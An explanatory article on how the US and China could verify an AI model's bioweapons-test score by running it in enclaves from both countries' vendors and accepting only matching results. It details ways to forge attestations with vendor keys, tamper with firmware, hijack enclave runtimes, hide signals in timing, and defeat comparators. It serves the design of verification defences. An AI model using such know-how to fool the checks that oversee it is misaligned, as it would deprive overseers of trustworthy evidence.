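# Running the same AI check on American and Chinese enclaves and accepting only matching results

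## What would a two-vendor enclave check do, and why not trust one chip?

A two-vendor enclave check is a proposed way for two rival states to verify a claim about an AI model when neither trusts the other's chips. They run the same test on the model once inside secure hardware (an enclave) from an American vendor and once inside an enclave from a Chinese vendor, and accept the result only if both runs give the same answer. The idea comes from recent research on how states could verify AI agreements, much of it written with nuclear arms control in mind. As of December 2026, no publicly known agreement or pilot pairs an American enclave with a Chinese one.

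Suppose the United States and China have agreed to keep any model off the market if it correctly answers 200 or more questions on a 1,000-question test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. An American laboratory claims that its new model scores 140. China wants proof, but the laboratory will not hand over the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), because anyone who holds them can run the model, copy it or strip out its safeguards. China wants to keep the test questions secret too, because a laboratory that saw them in advance could train its model to get them wrong.

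The laboratory is called the prover, and China is the verifier. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies to cheat, and that the verifier is another such bloc trying to steal the prover's secrets. A bank that distrusts its cloud provider can still trust the company that made the provider's processors, but under Cankaya's assumption the chipmaker belongs to one of the two parties, so the other can't trust it.

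### How an enclave produces evidence

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a processor that the hardware closes off from everyone else using the machine, including its owner. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want to rent a computer without letting the provider read their data. Gloria Z (2026) explains the mechanism in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The processor typically encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it generates itself and keeps in protected registers. The owner's system software still allocates memory and disk space to the enclave, but it can read only ciphertext.

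Encryption hides the laboratory's weights and China's questions. China also has to know which program is handling them. So the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts. A hash is a short string derived from data in such a way that any change to the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. The chip folds each new hash into a running value:

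$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $c_i$ is the $i$-th component to load, and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value is the measurement. If the laboratory swapped the agreed test program for one that always prints "140", the measurement would change.

An attestation is a report containing the measurement and details of the chip and its firmware, signed with a key unique to that chip. The test program can add a hash of its output, which ties the score to the software that computed it. Before the run, China sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in the report so the laboratory can't replay an old attestation from a weaker model.

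China still needs a way to verify that the signing key sits in a real chip and not on somebody's laptop. The vendor fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it, and a chain of certificates leads back to the vendor's master key. That master key, with the hardware around it, is the root of trust. A large model needs several chips, so there may be more than one root. The central processor from Intel or AMD has its own chain of certificates, and so does an Nvidia H100 accelerator attached to it, but all three companies are American.

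Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify chip keys can in principle produce valid attestations for any measurement without having a chip. In the running case, an American agency with access to the vendor's master key could generate a new signing key on an ordinary computer and issue a certificate that lists it as the key of a genuine chip. It would then copy China's nonce and the measurement of the agreed program into an attestation, enter a score of 140, and sign it. China would check the nonce, the measurement, the signature and the certificate chain, and all four would pass even though no enclave had run the program.

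China could insist that inspectors watch a real machine do the work in person. That would stop the laptop version, but the vendor could still tamper with the firmware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a chip's designer usually also holds the authority to sign firmware updates. A designer could use that authority against China by making a real chip load firmware that misreports what it runs, even while the inspectors watched.

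### The match rule

The remedy is a second report that the same agency cannot forge. Under the match rule, the parties accept a score $s$ only if the American and Chinese attestations both verify against their vendors' roots, each carries the right nonce and the agreed measurement for its chip, and their scores, $s_A$ and $s_C$, both equal $s$. The measurements differ because the same source code compiles into different machine code on each chip.

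An American forger can still fabricate the American report, but the false 140 would not match the true score from the Chinese chip. To get the lie accepted, the forger would also have to subvert the Chinese hardware or steal the Chinese vendor's keys. The second enclave also protects the laboratory. If China relied on a Chinese enclave alone, a Chinese agency could sign a report that the model scored 300, and the laboratory would have no second report to dispute it with. With two enclaves, one side can still spoil the check by causing a mismatch, but it can't fake an agreed result on its own. The drawback is that the laboratory has to load its weights into a Chinese chip as well as an American one.

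The underlying principle has fairly broad support. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on hardware vendors headquartered in the same country. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a verifier could run a computation on devices from several suppliers to expose "uncoordinated backdoor activation". The comparison would not catch suppliers who coordinate, or two chips with the same flaw, because their wrong answers would match.

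### Why neither side can clear the other's silicon

China would need a second chip because it cannot take an American one apart and confirm that it is clean. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that this is out of reach for advanced processors. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and there is no known way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result on one is little evidence that another is clean.

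How serious this problem is depends on how many chips a cheater has to alter. Harack and colleagues observe that random inspection can constrain a cheater who needs many modified chips but fails where one is enough. An enclave check uses only a handful of chips, so one modified chip might be enough, but the small number also makes it practical to inspect almost every chip bought. China could buy 100 chips, pick one at random for the test, and grind down the other 99 layer by layer under an electron microscope. If a vendor had doctored a single chip, there would be a one-in-a-hundred chance that it was chosen for the test, and otherwise the microscope would find it. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues cite for Nvidia's H100, the 99 would cost about $3 million, which is not much for a treaty.

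The argument assumes that a microscope will reveal any tampering. Cankaya doubts this and cites researchers who built a hidden malicious function, called a hardware trojan, by changing how impurities are distributed in the silicon during manufacture. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, and Cankaya calls the result nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work that suggests close scanning of selected regions may catch even analogue trojans. They think inspectors could speed up the work, at considerable expense, by scanning many samples and layers in parallel. They add that scanning cannot rule out a backdoor in the published design itself, since the chip would match that design exactly, so someone has to check the design too.

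Nvidia, then, cannot prove that its chips have no backdoor. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement that TRT World quoted, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would give anyone remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons does not usually count as a penalty under Chinese law.

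Congress has since given Beijing more evidence to cite. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials check whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and either on-site audits or electronic location checks would qualify. Congress has been negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text due in December 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China protested in July against adding three export-control measures to that act.

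Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it rules out what China fears. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states in a heading that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. A vendor that built one by choice, or because an intelligence agency persuaded it to, would not obviously breach that clause.

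American suspicion of Chinese hardware is older. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission designated Huawei a national security threat, citing its ties to the Chinese state and military. The order covered telecommunications equipment, but Huawei also makes the Ascend AI chips, and a laboratory that had to load its model weights onto one would have the same worry about who controls the company.

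### One trusted chip, or two distrusted ones?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three routes to security hardware that rival states could rely on. The paper is about a guarantee processor, a device that would work alongside an AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. Anyone who wants to run the laboratory's test faces much the same choice among routes.

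The quickest route is to adapt an existing design and open it to international scrutiny. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, from March 2026, includes a proposal along these lines for model evaluations: both sides approve the code, and it runs in an enclave of the kind that Nvidia and Apple already sell. There is some practice to build on. Harack and colleagues cite an evaluation in secure enclaves that OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, described in December 2024. But MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, and Harack and colleagues say much the same of the whole technology. Aarne and Petrie give commercial reasons for this. Chipmakers design against ordinary criminals and rush to release ahead of competitors, while most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. (Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves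 by physical attack, a risk that grows when the prover owns the building.)

Gloria Z argues that the central problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware, and sees the way forward in open silicon, meaning published chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra that anyone can examine. Aarne and Petrie also find these projects promising. But a published design doesn't show whether the factory followed it, and Gloria Z concedes that fabrication remains opaque and that trust in the vendors who certify the keys is the biggest open question. Experts can also miss a weakness in a design that has been public for years. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards.

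They cite that history to argue for a second route, in which the rivals design a new chip together. Each has to justify to the other why it chose a feature over the alternatives, which makes a hidden weakness hard to slip in. Aarne and Petrie think this suits the tamper-resistant casing best, since nobody can verify physical defences as rigorously as software or logic. For the processor itself, Harack and colleagues expect the home governments of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to resist, because joint oversight of leading-edge production would expose those firms' trade secrets. The parties could instead use older, simpler chips that both can inspect, but those would run a large model far more slowly.

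The two-vendor check belongs to the third route, redundant designs. In the version that Aarne and Petrie sketch, everything passes through two security processors with the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. They expect this to work best with two blocs, each with members that trust one another. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the result if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. The cost seems tolerable to them because if security hardware added 5 percent to the price of an AI chip, doubling it would bring the increase to 10 percent.

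Even with two enclaves, both sides must trust the mechanism that compares the outputs, because anyone who can tamper with it can turn a mismatch into a match. Aarne and Petrie accept that this mechanism would need an enclosure both sides trust, and they suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs inside one another. Agreeing on an enclosure for a simple comparison is still much easier than agreeing on a processor with tens of billions of transistors.

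Cankaya would further reduce what both sides have to trust. Cankaya recommends in the draft that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" general-purpose processors and AI accelerators meant to win the trust of two rival states. As a precedent, Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. In Cankaya's design, each party relies on its own computers, and both have to trust only components like optical fibre splitters, which contain no logic and which an inspector can understand by looking at them. Cankaya also wants at least three separate computing systems, one of them trusted by a third party, and relies more on guards and inspections than on keys inside chips. A pair of enclaves alone would be cheaper than that system but less secure.

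Gloria Z has a partial answer to the nuclear precedent. Warhead inspectors were the only customers for their equipment, but companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, so commercial demand pays for much of the security work. Gloria Z admits, however, that a company gains little from hardening its product against a hostile state. Timing also favours Cankaya, who wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, while open silicon and joint design will take years.

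The two programmes can also conflict. If American and Chinese vendors both built their enclaves around the same open design, each government would find its own chip easier to trust, but one overlooked flaw could then corrupt both reports in the same way. Cankaya asks for devices that share as little code and architecture as possible for this reason. For a test like the laboratory's in the next few years, redundancy seems the better choice, because it can be used before anyone has worked out how to inspect advanced chips. It does need a Chinese enclave that can run the model and a comparator that neither side can corrupt.

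### Could mathematics replace the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof would let China check the score without trusting any of the laboratory's chips. It is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement has the form "I know a secret $w$ such that $C(x, w) = y$". Here $w$ is the set of weights, $x$ is the list of questions, $C$ is the model's computation and $y$ is its answers. The laboratory first publishes a commitment to its weights, a hash that fixes them without disclosing them. China then sends the questions, and the laboratory returns the answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The laboratory sees the questions, but only after committing to its weights, when it is too late to retrain the model.

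The obstacle is speed. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Cankaya gives figures for two systems published in 2024, so newer ones may do better. ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores with a terabyte of memory to prove a single run of a model with 81 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. zkLLM, which runs on graphics processors, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The pass takes roughly $5 \times 10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, which an A100 completes in well under a second, so the proof takes a few thousand times as long.

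This may be practical for a one-off test. A thousand questions, each fitting with its answer into 2,048 tokens, would take 803,000 seconds to prove on one A100, or just over nine days, and the laboratory could spread the work over many A100s. Proving time for zkLLM grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that trend held for a model 100 times larger, which nobody has shown, the same test would need about three months of A100 time. Continuous monitoring of a data centre would need far more, as would long agentic tests, in which a model works for hours and produces a vast number of tokens.

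Zero-knowledge proofs have other problems besides speed. They work on whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point arithmetic and round after almost every step. Unless the proof also reproduced the chip's rounding, the laboratory would be proving something about a close imitation of its model. Cankaya describes this as an open and intricate problem. Systems such as zkLLM hide the weights but require the laboratory to publish the model's architecture, including the number and arrangement of its layers, which many companies keep secret. Researchers have built proofs that hide the architecture too, but so far for image-recognition networks, not language models. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a plan B that would replace redundant hardware if the proofs mature.

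## How would the check run, step by step?

The closest published protocol for the laboratory's test, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), uses a single enclave. A model's owner and an auditor who distrust each other load the weights and the test into the enclave, which then publishes a signed score. Both have to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues add that the parties could run every step on several vendors' hardware and choose afterwards which attestation to believe. The match rule is stricter because it accepts a score only if both vendors' enclaves report it.

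Most of their protocol still applies with two vendors. The laboratory would not send its model weights abroad, so the American and Chinese machines would probably stand in a guarded room at its own data centre, with a few monitored links to the outside.

### Agreeing on the program and the questions

The two sides first agree on the source code of the test program, which loads the model, asks it the questions, grades the answers and outputs a score. Engineers from both countries read the code. They then need to know what measurement each chip will report when it runs only that code, so they use a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same binary, byte for byte. American and Chinese engineers each compile the program on their own computers, once for each chip, and compare hashes. This gives them two reference measurements, one per chip, that each side has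 worked out independently.

Firmware is harder to check, because vendors often keep its source code secret and an outsider can't rebuild it. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be feasible to revoke an untrusted vendor's cryptographic key so that the verifier, rather than the vendor, approves the chip's system software. China could then at least stop the American vendor from secretly installing new firmware on the chip after the inspection.

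The laboratory also has to accept a test it cannot read, so China could pad the test with easy questions to push the score over 200. Cryptographers have a standard remedy called cut-and-choose. China writes 2,000 questions, combines each with a random number so that nobody can guess the text, and publishes the hashes. A joint coin flip picks 1,000 questions for the test, and China reveals the other 1,000 for American experts to inspect. If ten of the 2,000 were unfair, the chance that the experts would see none of them would be about one in a thousand.

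*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin flip of this kind in a network device. Each side picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. After both commitments are published, the sides reveal their numbers, $a$ and $b$, and combine them into $a \oplus b$, where each bit is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither side can control the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

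The laboratory has to publish $h_W = H(W)$, the hash of its weights, before China reveals the spare questions. Otherwise, the laboratory could train the model to fail similar questions. China also publishes $h_Q$, the hash of the 1,000 questions in the test.

The two chips may also need the weights in different number formats. Schnabl and colleagues use a preparatory step in which an enclave converts the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the new version to the hash of the original. They used it to compress a model to fit into a small enclave. In a two-vendor check, it would let both final reports refer back to the same $h_W$.

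### Attesting the two machines

Each machine now starts up and loads the test program, which generates a new public key for encrypting messages to the enclave and a matching private key for decrypting them. The private key never leaves the enclave. The laboratory and China each send a nonce. The program hashes the two nonces and the public key together and has the chip include the hash in its attestation.

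Chips have a small field for such data. Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors and AI accelerators, provides 64 bytes in the reports from its DCU accelerators, enough for one SHA-512 hash. In Hygon's code library *csv-rs 0.1.0*, reports from the company's central processors also have a field for the program's own data.

The report has to include the public key because a genuine attestation does not by itself show who sent it. A thief could forward a real enclave's report to the laboratory and collect the weights on an ordinary computer. If the laboratory encrypts the weights with the key in the report, only the enclave that holds the private key can read them. IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, builds the same link between report and key into TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It aims to stop anyone from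 replaying, relaying or splicing together attestations.

Both sides check both reports before they send anything secret. The two measurements will differ, as they would for any program compiled for two kinds of chip, but a verifier can still tie both to one program. Xu, Xiang and colleagues, in *LATTE*, show how. Let $P$ be the portable code of a program and $R_i$ the supporting software, or runtime, that it needs on platform $i$. A build step $B_i$ combines the two into the contents of an enclave. The program has one portable identity, $I$, but a separate measurement, $M_i$, on each platform:

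$I = H(P), \qquad M_i = H_i(B_i(R_i, P))$

The hash function $H_i$ depends on the chip. Intel's SGX enclaves use SHA-256 and hash each page of memory as it loads. Penglai, a Chinese enclave design for RISC-V processors, uses the Chinese national standard SM3 and hashes memory from the lowest address to the highest.

Xu and colleagues write $I$ into the runtime before launch and make the runtime refuse any other program. The chip's measurement then includes $I$, so a verifier can calculate the $M_i$ that each platform should report. This prevents an attack they describe, which is possible when the chip measures only the runtime and the runtime then loads the program and reports $I$ itself. The attacker first loads a malicious program that exploits a bug and takes over the runtime. The chip made its measurement at launch, so the measurement still matches the expected value, but the hijacked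 runtime can now report the identity of the approved program while running something else.

The technique already has a prototype for Intel SGX, an American enclave design, and Penglai, a Chinese one. The prototype runs programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format, on central processors. Code for AI accelerators is usually written for one vendor's chips, so in the laboratory's test only the parts that handle questions and mark answers could easily be made portable this way.

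By the end of the run, each enclave will have reported the following items:

| Item | Same from both enclaves? | What each side checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No | The reference value for that chip |
| Certificate chain | No | The root key of that chip's vendor |
| Nonces | Yes | The numbers the two sides sent |
| Hash of the weights | Yes | The laboratory's commitment, $h_W$ |
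| Hash of the questions | Yes | China's commitment, $h_Q$ |
| Score | Yes | The other enclave's score |

### Running the test and opening the results

The laboratory encrypts its weights once under a random key, then encrypts that key separately for each enclave. China does the same with the test questions. Inside each enclave, the program decrypts the weights and questions, hashes them, and stops if either hash differs from its published commitment. Otherwise, it runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area within the enclave, so that hostile code hidden in the model or the test can't interfere with the hashing and signing.

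Running the test in an enclave can be slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, in an enclave on an ordinary central processor, where it processed 1.84 tokens a second. The same model at higher precision processed 202 tokens a second on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor without an enclave. If each of the 1,000 questions came to 100 tokens with its answer, the test would take about 15 hours on the first machine and 8 minutes on the second. A frontier model is many times larger, so the check would need accelerators with their own enclaves. Baker and colleagues report a single-vendor trial with a leading company, a pilot of confidential safety evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined.

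The order in which the enclaves publish their scores also matters. Suppose an American agency has doctored the American chip, and the Chinese chip reports its score first. If that score is 300, the agency can make the American chip report 300 too, which hides the tampering. It can then wait to report a false score until it has also subverted the Chinese chip.

To prevent this, each enclave can publish its score in sealed form. Beforehand, each side gives the enclave from its own vendor a long secret random number, $r_i$. When the test ends, enclave $i$ signs and publishes

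$d_i = H(i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, r_i)$

where $s_i$ is its score and $i$ is a label for the enclave, which stops one from copying the other's digest. The random number is essential because there are only 1,001 possible scores. Without it, anyone could hash them all and see which one fitted. Once both digests are public, the two sides reveal their random numbers, and anyone can recover the scores by exactly that method. A cheat has to choose its lie before it knows what the other chip found.

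The final attestation covers the digest, the nonces, $h_W$ and $h_Q$, so neither side can later attach a score to a different model or test. If the scores match, the parties accept the result. They could also agree to disclose less. Baker and colleagues suggest having the prover check that a test outputs very little, such as "pass" or "fail", to limit what the verifier could extract. For the laboratory, a single bit indicating whether the score was below 200 would be enough to determine compliance.

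### Can one program check both countries' reports?

Trustee, an open-source attestation program, already accepts evidence from both American and Chinese central processors. Its developer, the Confidential Containers project, lists Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP among the supported platforms, along with Hygon CSV, the enclave technology in China's Hygon processors.

Red Hat's *Introducing confidential containers trustee attestation services solution overview and use cases* describes Trustee, which has one service that checks the attestation and another, the key broker, that holds secrets and releases them only if the check succeeds. This suits two parties who distrust each other. The laboratory could run its own copy of Trustee, whose broker would hold the key to the weights, and China could run another, whose broker would hold the key to the questions. Each side would check both machines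 with software that its own engineers had read and compiled.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes a production system on Hygon CSV that builds on Trustee and adds a second root of trust. The machine contains a TPM, a cheap standard security chip, and the customer chooses the authority that certifies the TPM's key. An attestation can then carry evidence from both roots. If the United States certified the TPM in the Chinese machine, someone who had stolen Hygon's master key could no longer fabricate a complete report on a laptop. But Hygon's processor would still control the enclave's memory, so the TPM would not protect the laboratory from a backdoor in that processor.

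Chinese developers have built similar tools. Asterinas' *Jinzhao Attest* (2023) defines one report format and one policy language for several kinds of enclave. It can generate and verify reports for Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, and can verify but not generate reports for Huawei's Kunpeng processors. openEuler (2024), a Chinese open-source operating system project, offers a unified attestation framework called secGear.

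Verification is less settled for accelerators, which would do most of the computing in the laboratory's test. Nvidia's documentation for confidential containers uses Trustee as the remote verifier, and Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, part of a product manual, describes how Trustee can check Nvidia's graphics processors through the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. China would be unlikely to accept a verdict from a service that Nvidia runs, but it could instead run the local verifier in a tool that Nvidia also supplies.

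On the Chinese side, Hygon's open-source library can request an attestation from each DCU accelerator in a machine. To verify one, it compares the nonce with the expected value, then follows the signatures from Hygon's root key through an intermediate signing key and the chip's own key to the report. An American verifier could save the certificates in advance and run these checks offline.

Huawei's formats would take more work. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* describes attestations from its QingTian system that use Huawei's own certificate authority, and neither QingTian nor Kunpeng appears on the Confidential Containers list. Writing another parser is ordinary engineering, but getting two governments to agree on the reference values it should accept would probably take longer.

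### Who compares the results?

For the laboratory's test, each side can compare the results itself, so nobody needs a comparator that both sides trust. Once both signed digests and both random numbers are public, China can check them on a Chinese computer and the United States on an American one. If China falsely announced a mismatch, the United States could publish the same reports and let other governments check them.

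That changes if a machine has to act on the comparison before anyone sees the results. The laboratory might insist that nothing from the Chinese enclave leave the room until the American one has produced the same output, in case the message contains part of the model's weights instead of a score. Someone then has to control the machine that holds the message back until the outputs match.

The enclaves could compare the scores themselves. Rats-TLS is a protocol for encrypted connections that CCZoo, a collection of confidential-computing software, presents as a way for two different kinds of enclave to verify each other's evidence. The *rats-tls* code covers both AMD SEV-SNP and Hygon CSV. The American and Chinese enclaves could exchange scores over such a connection, and each could release its score only if the two agreed. But an enclave corrupted by its own maker could ignore this rule and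 release anything, so the exchange would not stop the leak that worries the laboratory.

Aarne and Petrie put the comparator inside a locked box instead. Their redundant design modifies an earlier one from *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), in which each AI accelerator shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a single security processor. All the accelerator's traffic passes through that processor, which can encrypt or block it. New firmware needs signatures from an agreed number of parties. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and destroys the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

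In the redundant version, the box holds two such processors, one from each bloc. A cheater would have to break through both blocs' nested enclosures to force a match. Aarne and Petrie treat the wiring as out of scope and say only that it would be somewhat complicated.

They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. China would then have a strong reason to make the enclosures around American chips hard to open. This swap would not work for the security processor, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

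Their figure for the added cost covers only the security hardware. The box still contains one accelerator from one vendor. If a backdoor made that accelerator give wrong answers to the biological questions, both security processors would receive the same wrong answers and their results would match. The design is therefore better suited to enforcing rules about how a chip may be used than to checking the chip's arithmetic. For the laboratory's test, the parties would have to duplicate the accelerator as well, which costs far more per machine but is needed for only a handful of them.

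### Comparing without a shared comparator

Engineers have long used comparison to contain parts they don't trust. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya names several precedents:

- N-Variant Systems runs differently built versions of one program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs a single input that defeats every version at once.
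- SAFER PATH uses a small trusted component to manage banks of processors that may contain hardware trojans. The prototype had 30 cores on one reprogrammable chip, but they were identical, although the security argument relies on diverse ones.
- TrustGuard places a simple device called a sentry between a computer and the outside world. The sentry redoes the processor's arithmetic and lets results out only if they are correct. Its designers described the prototype's logic in just 3,543 lines of code.

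SAFER PATH and TrustGuard both rely on one small component that everybody has to trust, and two rival states have no such component. Cankaya's auditing environment instead gives each party its own comparator.

The check runs on small clusters in the prover's data centre, with at least one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party. The clusters are cut off from outside networks. Optical splitters copy every input to all of them. After each cluster runs the computation, splitters copy its output to the others, and nothing leaves unless the outputs match.

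An agreed result must then reach the verifier without any hidden signal in the light or its timing. In the laboratory's case, an American gateway would convert the message from light to electricity and back, then send it on at a time the gateway sets. China has no reason to trust that gateway, so another splitter would return a copy of the outgoing light to the Chinese cluster, which would compare it with the message it sent. The laboratory could therefore block a message but could not alter one without the Chinese cluster detecting the change.

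Cankaya distinguishes three ways an audit can fail. If the prover cannot supply data that fits an earlier commitment, it has failed outright. If the clusters cannot reproduce the prover's claimed output, the prover may have lied about the computation or something may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree among themselves, the parties also investigate, and the environment discloses nothing.

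The entry point needs more work. Some device has to emit the light before the first splitter divides it, and Cankaya lists how to feed in data and how to power the clusters securely as open questions. In the laboratory's test, the commitments would cover part of this gap, because each enclave hashes what it receives and an honest one would detect any change the sender had made to the weights or the questions.

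Another obstacle is that a processor simple enough for China to trust completely would be too slow to run a frontier model. Cankaya proposes splitting each side's cluster in two. A small trusted device, the instructor, handles only easy jobs such as comparing bits and checking signatures, and sends the heavy computation to a fast, untrusted machine, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so the executor can't simply copy it. In principle, China could then use American accelerators as executors.

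Cankaya argues that an executor that doesn't know the claim can pass only by computing correctly. That seems too strong when the prover and the executor's maker are on the same side. Suppose American accelerators contain a hidden function that changes correct biological answers to particular wrong ones. The laboratory runs the test on such a chip and claims a score of 140. China's executor has the same hidden function, so it also gets 140 without seeing the claim. China could guard against this by recomputing a random sample of answers on slower Chinese processors, or by using Chinese accelerators throughout. So an independent second vendor is useful even with an instructor in charge.

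### After the test

A passing result is of little use if the laboratory then sells a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running the model in an enclave during both evaluation and deployment, and checking that the code and weights are the same. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave that serves customers looks up the published test result, hashes the weights it receives, and stops if they differ from the tested weights. Customers can also get an attestation that each answer came from the tested model.

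The laboratory could still run another model on ordinary servers. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world, would make that harder to hide. It hashes all the traffic and sends China only the hashes. China later picks some at random, and the laboratory has to produce the original data for inspection in a secure facility. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random challenges will catch at least one false record with probability

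$1 - (1 - p)^k$

With 3,200 challenges, China would have a 96 percent chance of noticing that one record in a thousand was false.

The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. A Chinese processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the laboratory a copy of everything the processor sends, so the laboratory can recompute the hashes from its own records and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The hashes then pass through an American device that releases them on a schedule, to remove any signal hidden in their timing. A second splitter lets the Chinese processor check that the American device has not changed them. The gateway uses random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry secret messages, and both sides supply these numbers through the coin flip.

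Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software but have not built one. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Guards would also have to make sure no other line left the building. If the two sides' processors disagreed, one of them would have to raise an alarm over a channel that the other side could not jam or fake. Cankaya lists this problem as unsolved.

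## What does a match prove, and what does a mismatch prove?

If the American and Chinese enclaves both report 140, either the model scored 140 or both enclaves are broken. An enclave counts as broken here if somebody can make it sign a false score, whether with the vendor's keys, doctored firmware or a probe on the circuit board. Take a model whose true score is 300, well over the limit of 200, and an American agency that wants to pass it off as a 140:

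| American enclave | Chinese enclave | Scores reported | Outcome under the match rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 300 and 300 | The parties accept the true score |
| Broken | Sound | 140 and 300 | No accepted score |
| Sound | Broken | 300 and some other number | No accepted score |
| Broken | Broken, but under someone else's control | Two numbers chosen separately | Almost certainly no accepted score |
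| Broken | Broken, under the same control | 140 and 140 | The parties accept a false score |

Only the last row gives the agency what it wants. Disabling the Chinese enclave would not be enough. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya notes that a cheating prover has to make the verifier's hardware produce plausible false results, because the verifier would notice if the hardware stopped responding. If a Chinese agency had also secretly compromised the Chinese enclave, the two false results would probably differ, since the Americans want a low score and the Chinese a high one.

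The fourth row holds only if many scores are possible. If each enclave reported only "pass" or "fail", there would be just one possible wrong answer, so two enclaves that were wrong for unrelated reasons would still agree. Comparing a hash of all 1,000 answers and disclosing only the pass or fail would be safer, but the chips would then have to agree on every answer, and properly working chips from different vendors often don't.

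A match gives each government only as much confidence in the score as it has in its own enclave. China has to assume that an American agency controls the American enclave, so the American report adds nothing to China's confidence. The United States likewise relies only on the American enclave. Running the check on both enclaves still lets the two governments trust the same score.

A match can also become weaker evidence later. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat a firmware version as insecure as soon as anyone finds a flaw in it. If researchers found a flaw in the Chinese chip's firmware a year after the test, China would have to ask whether an American agency had already known about it, and might want to repeat the test.

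### Either side can block a result

A government can block a result using only its own enclave. China could make its chip report 300 for a model that scored 140, or refuse to reveal the random number that opens its sealed score. The false report is the better option, because everyone can see who refused.

How much this veto matters depends on what the treaty requires when no score is accepted. If the model has to stay off the market, China can delay an American competitor by spoiling a test. If the laboratory may sell the model in the meantime, an American agency can make its own chip report nonsense to prevent a model from failing. Keeping the model off the market is the safer default for a treaty about biological weapons. It also gives each government the same power to block the other's companies, which may make both a little more reluctant to use it.

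Baker and colleagues note that a party that refuses to cooperate can be presumed to be in violation of a treaty, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption works when guards turn an inspector away at the gate, but not when results mismatch, because nobody can tell from the two scores which side failed to cooperate.

An accidental fault in either machine can also block a result. If each machine independently completes the test properly 99 percent of the time, both do so about 98 percent of the time, so the two-vendor check fails about twice as often as a check on a single enclave.

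### Who designed the chip, and who holds it?

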